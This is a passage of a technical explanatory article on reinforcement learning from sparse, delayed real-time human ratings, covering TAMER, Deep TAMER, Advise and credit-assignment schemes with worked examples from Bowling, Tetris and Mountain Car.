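# Learning Reward Models from Sparse Real-Time Human Feedback in High-Dimensional Tasks

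## Rating an agent while it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. In most applications code computes the reward, such as the part of a video game that keeps score. In learning from real-time human feedback, a person called the trainer watches the agent act and occasionally signals approval or disapproval, and the agent has to learn from those signals which actions the trainer would approve of. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) calls this real-time evaluative feedback, and *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) defines it in essentially the same way, as a person rating the behaviour with a number while watching it. The problem is hardest when the agent sees only raw images and the signals are few and late.

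Training an agent to play the Atari 2600 game Bowling has all of these features. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people each trained one. The screen shows about 20 images a second, and at each image the agent does nothing, moves up, moves down, or bowls. It moves its character up or down to a good spot and releases the ball, and at one point while the ball rolls it may add spin in either direction. The trainer watches and gives feedback, which Warnell and colleagues describe only as a number that is larger when the trainer thinks better of the behaviour. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) lists this feedback as binary, so we can picture two keys, one for good (+1) and one for bad (−1), with each press giving one feedback signal. The trainers first played two games themselves and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenter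 then reset the agent, and the session that counted lasted 15 minutes.

### The vocabulary, with Bowling as the example

Such a session is divided into time steps, here of about a twentieth of a second each. The state, *s*, is the information the agent acts on at a given step. In the Bowling sessions, the state was the two most recent screen images in greyscale (a single image would not show which way the ball is moving). The action, *a*, is the move the agent makes. The policy, π, gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, that action can be written simply as π(*s*).

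The environment reward, *r*, is the score that the task itself gives, in this case the points for fallen pins. An ordinary agent tries to maximise the return, *G*, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Suppose the pins fall 60 time steps, or three seconds, after the agent releases the ball, and earn ten points. With γ = 0.99, those points count for about 5.5 at the moment of release. With γ = 0.9, they count for about 0.02, so the agent would have little reason to aim. As γ approaches 0, the agent comes to value only immediate reward. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) calls such an agent myopic, which is the standard term.

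The action value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. If the agent knew the action values of the best possible policy, it could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms therefore estimate *Q*.

The reward model, *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*), predicts how the trainer would rate action *a* in state *s*. Warnell and colleagues assume that the trainer judges by a hidden function *H*, which the trainer understands but cannot write out, and *Ĥ* is the agent's estimate of *H*. The agent can use *Ĥ* in the same way as *Q*, by picking the action with the highest value, but *Q* predicts a sum of environment rewards over time, while *Ĥ* predicts a single rating. The Deep TAMER agent is myopic because it takes the action with the best predicted rating and ignores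 what comes after.

Even in a game where the points arrive seconds after the throw, this is less of a handicap if the trainer, who knows the game, approves of a well-aimed throw because of where the ball will end up. The rating then already accounts for the later result, so the agent does not need to look ahead. Whether people really rate this way is an open question, and the methods are based on different assumptions about it.

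### Large inputs, few signals, late signals

Each of the two greyscale images measures 160 by 160 pixels, so a state consists of 51,200 numbers, which researchers call high-dimensional. A table with one entry per state is useless because the trainer will almost never see the same pixels twice. A rating has to carry over to other screens that are similar in the ways that matter, and the agent has to learn which ways those are. The ball takes up a handful of pixels, and the rest is mostly scenery. Even a linear model, about the simplest function that can take images as input, needs one weight for every pixel value and action, or 204,800 weights for Bowling's four actions.

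Against this stands a small amount of feedback. The trainers gave roughly one signal every 25 time steps, which is one every second and a quarter. Fifteen minutes contain about 18,000 time steps, so this rate yields some 720 signals; Warnell and colleagues put the typical total on the order of 1,000. Feedback that covers only a small share of the time steps is sparse, and here the share is about 4 per cent. The silence in between is hard to interpret. A trainer who presses nothing may be satisfied or undecided, or may simply be looking at the pins. Arakawa and colleagues note that people do not always respond even when the agent does the right thing, and that the frequency of feedback varies a great deal from one person to the next. (The word "sparse" also describes environment rewards, when a task seldom gives points. Bowling is sparse in both respects, and Warnell and colleagues suspect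 that the rare points are the reason why ordinary algorithms did badly at it.)

The signals also arrive some time after the action that the trainer has in mind. Part of this delay is reaction time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) assumes that the person is always evaluating behaviour from a number of time steps ago. In Bowling, the larger part of the delay arose because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so feedback typically came 2 to 4 seconds after a throw or a spin. In that time the agent takes another 40 to 80 actions, and at the average rate the trainer sends one to three other signals.

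Arakawa and colleagues point out that the agent cannot stop and wait for feedback, because the game continues. They also found that feedback can harm a learning algorithm that treats it as immediate. The agent cannot assume a fixed delay either, since the lag changes with the trainer's concentration and the difficulty of what is on the screen. The delay would matter less if signals were plentiful, because wrong guesses about which action a signal refers to would tend to average out. With a thousand signals and tens of thousands of input values, they may well not, so the delay, the scarcity of feedback and the size of the input cannot really be treated separately.

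### Why the agent cannot learn at its usual pace

Agents could already learn from pixels when these experiments took place. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, counts learning a policy from pixels as a major achievement. DQN is an example of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers represents the policy or the action values. But according to Warnell and colleagues, such methods needed tens of millions of video frames of experience to find good strategies for Atari games.

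At 20 images a second, a person would need about 139 hours to watch ten million frames, or three and a half working weeks of 40 hours. Giving one signal every 25 frames would take 400,000 key presses. The two deep algorithms that Warnell and colleagues used for comparison normally train for 50 to 100 million steps, which would take 29 to 58 days of continuous watching at the same speed. Ordinary training avoids this wait because a simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies at once (one of the two algorithms ran 16 copies in parallel), but a person can't give useful feedback on 16 sped-up games at the same time.

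Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reach the same conclusion on grounds of cost. They argue that using a person's feedback directly as the reward is prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they estimate that the amount of feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, still describe a "human bottleneck" in training physical robots, where fatigue, slow reactions and expense limit how long a supervisor can stay involved. Their supervisors correct the robot or take over the controls, which is more work than rating it, but a person who rates gets tired too. Arakawa and colleagues therefore assume that the trainer will leave at some point, quite possibly before the agent has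 finished learning.

The agent must learn far more from each signal than an ordinary agent learns from each reward, and it must compute quickly enough to change its behaviour while the trainer is still watching.

Ordinary deep reinforcement learning needs much less experience than it did in 2017, which weakens part of the original argument. The Atari 100k benchmark, which *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) still uses, allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. That is less than two hours of play per game, which a person could watch in full. But the results are uneven. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best of the agents compared averaged about 1,200 points on Alien, against a human reference score of 7,128, and 292 on Amidar, against 1,720. Training is also slow. *Accurate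 and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that 100,000 actions of Breakout took its own method 17 hours on one graphics card and a competing method 75 hours, so a trainer would spend most of that time waiting while the game was paused.

Deep reinforcement learning no longer struggles with Bowling. When Warnell and colleagues chose the game, several recent methods scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) reports that an agent by Badia and colleagues later surpassed human-level performance on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It is therefore no longer obvious that a human trainer is worth the effort when a task has a reliable score and a simulator that needs little compute. The case for live ratings is stronger for tasks without such a score.

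### Judging what one cannot do or define

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Conant (2018) gives the example of a basketball fan who cannot shoot a three-pointer but can tell whether someone else is good at it. The example appears in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, an article from the press office of the US Army Research Laboratory, where part of the Deep TAMER team worked. For some tasks, no demonstrator exists. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which a person would struggle to steer through the desired movement. Where demonstrations exist, Warnell and colleagues object that an agent whose goal is to imitate them will typically do no better than the person who gave them.

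Writing the goal as a reward function is also difficult. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The function has to work from the robot's sensor data, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, go further and say that we cannot rely on hand-written reward functions at all for complex real-world problems. A trainer can rate behaviour without knowing how to perform the task or define it in code.

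Bowling is an imperfect example of this because the game keeps score and every trainer had played it. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that outscored them, which supports the narrower claim that rating can take an agent beyond the trainer's own level of play. The sessions cannot show that ratings are enough where no score exists, because Warnell and colleagues used the score to tell that the agents had become good.

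Human ratings may also speed up learning, even on tasks that have a score. When the environment reward comes only at the end of a long task, the agent has to propagate it back step by step to the early actions that earned it. Arakawa and colleagues note that the estimated value of an action changes exponentially more slowly the further away the reward is. A human rating, though imperfect, arrives within a few seconds and so shortens that distance. The researchers Conant interviewed also hope that an attentive trainer could keep a robot from driving into a wall or off a cliff, though an Atari game can't test that.

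Besides rating an agent live, a person can also teach it by demonstrating the task or comparing recorded clips. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent tries to imitate it, whereas a live rating only indicates how good the agent's own behaviour was. To compare clips, the person watches two short excerpts of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, and picks the better one without having to keep pace with the agent as it acts.

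Building a system that learns from live ratings involves several choices. A table or a linear function may be enough for the reward model if the states are simple. The builder also needs a rule for matching late signals to earlier actions and, for images, a way to train a deep network on about a thousand signals. Another choice is whether to treat a signal as a rating of the action itself or as a comparison with the agent's current policy, and how much weight to give it relative to the environment reward. The builder also has to decide how to collect denser feedback, what takes over when the trainer leaves, and whether comparisons would work better than ratings that drift or conflict. Finally, the trained agent has to be tested in a way that would expose a failure.

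## What tables and linear models learned from live feedback

Before deep networks, agents that learned from live ratings stored what they had learned in a table, with one entry for each action in each state, or in a short list of weights. Either can work with a thousand ratings or fewer if someone has already reduced the task to a few states or a few meaningful numbers.

### Feedback as extra reward

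The most direct approach is to treat a key press as if the game had awarded points. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) traces this idea to Isbell and colleagues in 2001 and says later studies found it more efficient to use this feedback as information about the policy.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied how people train a simulated robot by reward. The robot worked in a virtual kitchen and learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of action values. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe its reward at each step as the sum of the trainer's feedback, *h*, and the environment reward, *r*. The usual Q-learning update then becomes

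Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where *s*′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the entry.

Thomaz and Breazeal found that people used the reward button for what they wanted the robot to do next as well as for what it had already done, contrary to what this formula assumes. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) recounts that when trainers could attach a reward to a particular object, 15 of 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that the robot had never handled. The update credits such praise to whatever the robot has just done. Thomaz and Breazeal then let trainers guide the robot's next action, and a second user study showed significant improvements on several measures.

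Trainers also gave more praise than criticism overall, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page about these experiments. That is a problem for an agent that adds up future rewards. If a trainer gives +1 for every reasonable-looking step and γ is 0.99, an agent that wanders forever can expect a return of 100, while finishing the task ends the praise. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues saw loops in practice in *Policy Shaping* (2013). They added feedback to the reward in a small version of Pac-Man, and when the feedback was rare or unreliable, the character sometimes moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until a ghost approached.

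### Feedback as a vote on the right action

Griffith and colleagues proposed to keep feedback out of the reward altogether. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", on the action the agent has just taken. The trainer is assumed to know the best action, but a label agrees with it only with probability *C*, the consistency of the feedback. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action *a* in state *s*, the probability that the action is optimal is

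C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of getting *m* "right" and *n* "wrong" labels is proportional to C^m (1 − C)^n if the action is optimal, and to (1 − C)^m C^n if it isn't. With even prior odds, the common factors cancel and only the difference, m − n, remains. If C = 0.8, the probability that the action is optimal is 0.8 after one "right" label, 0.94 after two, and 0.5 after one "right" and one "wrong".

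Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has only one optimal action, so a vote for one action counts against the others. The weight of action *a* becomes

C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

Suppose Pac-Man can move in four directions and the trainer has labelled "left" as correct once. The weights are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for each other direction, which normalize to probabilities of 57 and 14 per cent. After three such labels, the probability of left is 96 per cent. The counts don't change when the trainer gives no feedback.

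The agent also learns from the score, using a version of Q-learning that stores a probability distribution in each table entry instead of a single number. From these distributions it estimates the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the labels and rescales the result. The more certain estimate therefore has more influence, and nobody has to decide how many points a "yes" is worth.

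In the experiments, a simulated trainer gave the feedback. Pac-Man had a 5 by 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road, had a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Griffith and colleagues scored each method by the reward it gained over 300 games, with zero set to the result of the same learner without feedback. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, while adding the feedback to the reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the simulated trainer labelled half of the actions and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise still led on Frogger with 0.22, but on Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below the 0.25 of a method that used the feedback to bias the choice of action.

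Δ is a number attached to an action, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. But the agent never adds Δ to the score or passes it back to earlier states, so praise cannot build up around a loop. The evidence is weaker because no person gave any of the feedback and every label arrived in time to refer to the latest action. Griffith and colleagues left matching late signals to future work. They also had to supply *C* in advance. Guessing 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 made the feedback nearly useless, while guessing 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, though they warn that overestimating *C* can lead to a worse policy when feedback is very rare.

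### TAMER, a weighted sum of features

A table keeps a separate record for every state. Knox and Stone (2008) designed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) so that a rating would carry over to states the trainer had never seen. It learns a reward model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), from the trainer's feedback alone. They first tried it on Tetris, where differently shaped pieces of four blocks fall onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high, and a full row disappears, or is "cleared".

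The agent did not see the board as an image. A program summarised it in features, which are numbers that a person has chosen because they matter to the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework*, list 21 of them: the heights of the ten columns, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column, and the number of holes, meaning empty squares with a filled square somewhere above them. An action was the final placement of a piece, and the program could work out what the board would look like afterwards. The agent described each placement by the change it would make to every feature, φ₁ to φ₂₁. The reward model is a weighted sum of those changes:

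Ĥ(s, a) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₂₁φ₂₁

All the weights start at zero. For each new piece, the agent computes Ĥ for every legal placement and takes the one with the highest prediction, breaking ties at random. While the next piece falls, the trainer can press *p* to approve of the last placement or *n* to disapprove, several times for emphasis. The agent adds up the presses to get *h* and corrects each weight:

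wᵢ ← wᵢ + α ( h − Ĥ(s, a) ) φᵢ

Suppose the first placement makes two new holes and raises the tallest column by one square, and the trainer presses *n* twice, so *h* is −2. We ignore the other features here. The prediction was 0, so the error is −2. With α = 0.01, the weight for holes drops to −0.04 and the weight for the tallest column to −0.02. The agent would now predict −0.10 for the same change on any board, including boards it has never seen, and would prefer a placement that leaves no holes.

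A prediction of −0.10 is still far from the trainer's −2, and with so few signals and such small steps it may never reach it. Knox and Stone point out that this does not matter as long as Ĥ ranks the actions as the trainer would. Since silence is ambiguous, the agent makes no correction when the trainer gives no feedback.

The agent never tries actions at random. If it takes a bad action, the trainer's disapproval lowers the prediction for that action until another action has a higher one. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but it depends on a trainer who recognises the bad actions. The model also has to rate actions, not just states. Knox, Fasel and Stone report that a model of the state alone produced no appreciable learning. They suggest that such a model would require the trainer to rank all the game's states correctly, whereas a model of state and action only has to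 rank the few actions available at the moment.

### Why a discount factor of zero makes the problem supervised

Supervised learning fits a function to examples that come with the answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". Reinforcement learning normally lacks such answers. In Q-learning, the agent learns towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), and the second term comes from its own table. Early in training this estimate is wrong, and it changes whenever the table changes. An error in one state can therefore spread to the states that lead to it.

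With γ = 0, the second term disappears. If the trainer's feedback also replaces the environment reward, only *h* is left, a number the trainer supplied for a known state and action. Each signal is then a labelled example, and learning Ĥ is ordinary regression. Knox and Stone described how to turn a working reinforcement learning program into a TAMER agent by setting γ to zero, learning from *h* instead of *r*, skipping the update when *h* is zero, always taking the best-rated action, and lowering the step size to 0.01 or less. They also removed the mechanism that spreads a reward over earlier actions. Removing it is safe only when the trainer can respond to each action before the next one.

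As with the throws in Bowling, the trainer has to look ahead because the agent does not. In an example from Knox, Fasel and Stone, a checkers trainer must immediately disapprove of a move that loses no pieces but leads to a lost game. A trainer who rated only what had just happened on the board would produce a short-sighted player, and nothing in the algorithm could correct it.

Even then, the examples differ from those in a textbook problem, because the agent's choices determine which actions the trainer can label and the meaning of the labels may change. Knox, Fasel and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. Their thin evidence came from Isbell's software agent Cobot, which received less feedback over time from people in an online text world even as it learned their preferences. TAMER handles this only by giving recent feedback more weight. COACH, a later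 method that also has a linear version, assumes that feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five had a background in artificial intelligence, and four had none in computer science. Their first two runs were practice, and only the third, with a new agent, counted. According to the instructions, training would take about 15 minutes. Knox and Stone told the trainers nothing about the features or the algorithm. They offered the best trainer a choice of Russian vodka or dinner, so the trainers may have tried harder than ordinary users would.

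By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think the agent could get any better. Compared with published results for agents that learned Tetris without a trainer, TAMER started far ahead and finished far behind:

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for the best |
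|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Knox and Stone also tried Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning, which was clearing only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Their claim that TAMER learns more than ten times faster holds when learning is measured in games. The advantage in hours is less clear, since a computer can play thousands of games of simulated Tetris with nobody watching. The number of attempts matters more for a robot, which wears out or crashes while it practises.

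The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Knox and Stone suspected either that TAMER was held back by making small corrections, one signal at a time, or that the features could describe an excellent policy but not the trainer's ratings. The features did matter a great deal. For a public demonstration in 2009, Knox and Stone added two measurements of deep gaps between columns and the squares of all the features, for a total of 46. By their informal estimate, a good trainer could then get the agent to clear five to ten times as many lines per game. A person had to think of these additions because the agent could not create new features from feedback.

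Mountain Car tested the method at a faster pace. A car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum, and it loses a point for every time step it takes. The state consists of only two continuous numbers, but the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate actions one at a time. The agent therefore spread each feedback signal over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. Its linear model used overlapping bump-shaped functions spread across the state space as features, each responding most strongly near its own centre.

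Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, and the first agent counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two Sarsa(λ) agents that used the same kind of features. They had tuned one to do well over the first three episodes and the other over the first 20, trying 50 or more settings for each. On average, the human-trained agents consistently beat the agent tuned for three episodes. They beat the agent tuned for 20 for five episodes and then roughly matched it, and they lost fewer points than either over the whole run. The comparisons favored Sarsa(λ) because they left out its practice during tuning. Agents with the five best trainers beat both Sarsa(λ) agents throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the one tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

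People helped most at the beginning, but a well-tuned agent could do better in the long run, so Knox and Stone proposed combining human feedback with the environment reward.

### Why these designs stop at images

Even games much smaller than Bowling can need a table too large for a trainer to fill in. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 by 6 grid with four cars, which gave 33,360 states. With five actions in each state, the table has 166,800 entries, and a trainer who gave a thousand signals would fill in at most 0.6 per cent of them. Advise still helped in this larger game, but its simulated trainer labelled half of all actions over as many as 50,000 games. With images, the same screen almost never appears twice, so the share is practically zero.

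A linear model can at least give a prediction for an image it has never seen. But for Bowling it needs 204,800 weights, more than 200 for every feedback signal in a 15-minute session, so many different sets of weights would fit the trainer's ratings equally well. TAMER arrives at a particular set because the weights start at zero and each correction adds a scaled copy of the image that was on the screen. The prediction for a new image then depends on how much its bright pixels overlap with those of the images the trainer rated, and most of that overlap comes from the scenery rather than the ball.

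More feedback would not solve the problem, because a linear model adds up the effects of its pixels separately. Suppose that after the first throw some pins are left standing, either high or low on the screen, and the character is about to release the ball from a high or a low position. Releasing it is good (+1) if the two match and bad (−1) if they don't. A linear model has one contribution for each position:

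Ĥ(ball high, pins high) + Ĥ(ball low, pins low) = Ĥ(ball high, pins low) + Ĥ(ball low, pins high)

Both sides contain the same four contributions, once each, plus the same background. The trainer's ratings add up to +2 on the left and −2 on the right, so no choice of weights can reproduce them. Separate weights for each action don't help, since the action is the same in all four cases. The model needs to represent where the ball is relative to the pins, and a sum over single pixels can't do that.

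A programmer could get around this by adding the distance between the ball and the nearest standing pin as a feature. The Tetris features did something similar. Whether an empty square is a hole depends on the squares above it, so a linear model that received the board's 200 squares separately could not count holes either. For Bowling, the programmer would have to write a program that finds the ball and the pins in the image, and then another one for the next game. The Tetris agent also relied on a program that predicted the board after each placement, and Bowling came with no comparable program.

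These limits are not flaws in TAMER's basic idea. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that a multilayer neural network could replace the linear model. But according to Warnell and colleagues, researchers had shown the method to work only in low-dimensional state spaces before Deep TAMER. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended policy shaping in a similar way in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replacing the table of votes with a neural network and testing it in simulation.

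### Where the simpler models are still better

When a task has a few good measurements, such as joint angles or distances to obstacles, a linear model needs far less feedback from the trainer. In Tetris, about 15 minutes of feedback had to determine only 21 weights. Each correction takes 21 multiplications and additions, so the agent can use a signal before its next move. The step size is the only setting the designer has to choose by hand.

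The result is also easy to inspect. If the weight for holes is positive, the designer can see that something has gone wrong without watching a game. Weights for features that move together need more careful reading. The tallest column rises only if one of the ten column heights does, so the model may divide the same effect between them arbitrarily. With policy shaping, the designer can look up a state and count how often the trainer called each action right or wrong.

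Linear TAMER may also be more stable. Knox and Stone report that the earlier Tetris agents they had data to check, which learned a value function, lost more than half of their best performance with further training, while TAMER clearly did not. However, most of the nine trainers had stopped giving feedback by then, so the evidence about TAMER comes from further training by one of the two researchers.

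## Matching late feedback to the right action

In Tetris, TAMER could attach each feedback key press to the latest placement, but in Bowling the agent takes dozens more actions before the trainer responds to a throw. The agent has to work out which of its earlier actions the signal refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. TAMER and Deep TAMER spread each signal over recent actions, giving more weight to those the trainer more likely had in mind.

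### From a delay to a weight

Knox and Stone worked out these weights for the 2009 version of TAMER. They assume a delay distribution, *f*, which gives the probability of each time lag between an action and the feedback meant for it. Suppose an action lasts from time tˢ to time tᵉ, and a signal arrives at time tᶠ. If the trainer was reacting to that action, the delay was at least tᶠ − tᵉ and at most tᶠ − tˢ. The weight of the action is the probability of a delay in that range, or the area under *f* between the two limits:

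w = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᶠ − tᵉ to x = tᶠ − tˢ

The weight is zero if the signal arrived before the action began, since a delay can't be negative. It is zero or close to zero if more time passed between the end of the action and the signal than the trainer would plausibly take to respond. Knox and Stone also exclude delays of less than 0.2 seconds, because a study of visual search suggests that people cannot react faster.

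In Mountain Car, each action lasts about 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as an action ends. That action corresponds to delays of 0 to 0.15 seconds, which are outside that range, so its weight is zero. The action before it corresponds to delays of 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, of which only the last 0.1 seconds are in the range, so its weight is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The two actions before that have weights of 0.375 each, and older actions have zero weight.

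The weights add up to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to exactly one action. They admit that this will sometimes be wrong but expect the effect to be small, since the method spreads credit over several recent actions anyway. Warnell and colleagues expect a signal to apply to several recent actions, and some actions to receive no feedback, but they compute the weights in the same way. In both cases the weight depends only on time, so when a trainer presses the "bad" key, a disastrous throw gets no more weight than a harmless pause that happened equally long before the key press.

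### A flat window or an early peak

For Bowling, Warnell and colleagues used a uniform distribution, in which all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. The range of 3.8 seconds covers 76 time steps of 0.05 seconds, and each gets a weight of 0.05 / 3.8, or about 0.013. (Warnell and colleagues give the lower limit as 0.2 seconds in their description of the method and as 0.28 in their comparison of distributions. The difference hardly matters, since the higher limit only raises each weight by about 2 per cent.)

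They compared this with a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, a gamma distribution with the parameters 2.0 and 0.28. Its curve rises quickly to a peak and then tails off. Knox and Stone do not say which parameter is which. If 2.0 is the shape and 0.28 the scale, the average delay is 2.0 × 0.28 = 0.56 seconds, a believable time for a quick reaction. If 0.28 were a rate, the average would be about seven seconds, which cannot be what they meant. With shape and scale, the density is

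f(x) = (x / 0.28²) e^(−x / 0.28)

and multiplying it by 0.05 seconds gives the approximate weight of one time step:

| Age of the action | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| 1 s | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 2 s | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 3 s | 0.013 | 0.00004 |

An action from three seconds ago gets some 300 times less weight from the gamma distribution than from the uniform one. (Knox and Stone's rule against delays under 0.2 seconds would change the curve a little. Moving the whole curve 0.2 seconds later, for instance, would double the weight at three seconds, but it would still be tiny.)

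Nine people trained agents with the uniform distribution and eight with the gamma distribution, and the agents with the uniform distribution learned to score better. Warnell and colleagues think this is probably because trainers waited for the pins to fall before giving feedback. The uniform distribution puts 53 per cent of its weight on the resulting delays of 2 to 4 seconds, while the gamma distribution puts 0.6 per cent there. An agent with the gamma distribution therefore credits nearly all of the feedback on a throw to whatever it did while the ball was rolling and the pins were falling.

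This result does not show that a uniform distribution is better in general. The gamma distribution failed at least partly because it peaked too early, and a similar curve centred on three seconds might have done at least as well as the uniform one. Warnell and colleagues didn't try one because data from human trainers is hard to obtain, and they call the comparison a small study. Poole and Lee describe the best choice of distribution as unclear and largely unexplored.

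### One error for each action, or one for the whole window

The agent also has to turn the weights into corrections of its reward model. Deep TAMER compares the signal with the prediction for each action separately. For a signal *h* and the actions in its window, numbered by *i*, the loss to minimise is

Σ wᵢ ( Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − h )²

Every action in the window has the full rating *h* as its target, and its weight determines how strongly the loss pulls the prediction towards *h*. If several signals cover the same action, the best prediction is the weighted average of those signals.

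TAMER instead makes one prediction for the whole window. In the 2009 algorithm, the agent adds up the features of the recent actions, each multiplied by its weight, and compares the resulting prediction with *h*. For a linear model, the correction that follows is a step of gradient descent on the loss

½ ( h − Σ wᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) )²

Warnell and colleagues print this formula with the square on Ĥ alone instead of on the whole bracket. That must be a typo, because the printed version would let an agent lower the loss without limit by predicting ever larger numbers.

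Suppose an agent takes three actions, A, B and C. A signal of +1 covers A and B equally, and a later signal of −1 covers B and C equally, so each weight is one half. Deep TAMER's loss gives A only +1 as a target, C only −1, and B both, so the best predictions are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

TAMER's loss only requires the average of A and B to be +1 and the average of B and C to be −1. The predictions 2, 0 and −2 meet both conditions, as do 1, 1 and −3, and 0, 2 and −4. All three solutions rank A above C, but they differ on whether A is better than B. A linear model with a separate weight for each action, all starting at zero, would learn 2, 0 and −2, which is a sensible ranking. In a deep network, one correction changes many predictions at once, so it is much harder to predict which solution the network will learn.

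TAMER's loss has an advantage when feedback is plentiful. Suppose A and B deserve +1 and C deserves −1. Each window contains two of these actions, and the trainer rates only one of them, each half of the time. Over many signals, the average rating is +1 for windows with A and B, and 0 for the other two pairs. Under TAMER's loss, only the correct predictions, 1, 1 and −1, fit all three averages. Deep TAMER's loss mixes each action's rating with those of its neighbours, so if the three pairs are equally common, it gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, however much feedback the agent collects. These predictions still rank the actions correctly, which is enough for an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction.

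With about a thousand signals, each spread over 76 time steps, a loss that determines a value for every action is the safer choice. Warnell and colleagues chose theirs for a different reason, that it better reflects the intuition that feedback applies to individual actions. They call this a hypothesis, and their comparison of Deep TAMER with TAMER cannot confirm it because Deep TAMER also differs in using a deep network and learning from each signal many times.

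Some later versions of TAMER multiply the feedback itself by the weight. Each action's target is then the sum of its shares of all the signals that may refer to it. In the example, the targets would be 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used this rule on a real robot, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same sum. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) also multiplies the feedback by a weight, taken from a gamma distribution. Because the signals are summed, a trainer can show emphasis by pressing repeatedly. However, an action that the feedback probably doesn't refer to gets a target close to zero, as if the trainer had rated it neutral. Deep TAMER would keep the full rating as the target but give it little influence.

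### How harmless actions take the blame

Suppose a Bowling trainer presses "bad" three seconds after a poorly aimed release. The release took one time step, but the window also contains the 20 steps before it, when the character may have been moving into position, and the 55 steps after it, when the agent mostly waited. The uniform distribution gives all 76 steps the same weight, so the release gets only 1.3 per cent of the blame.

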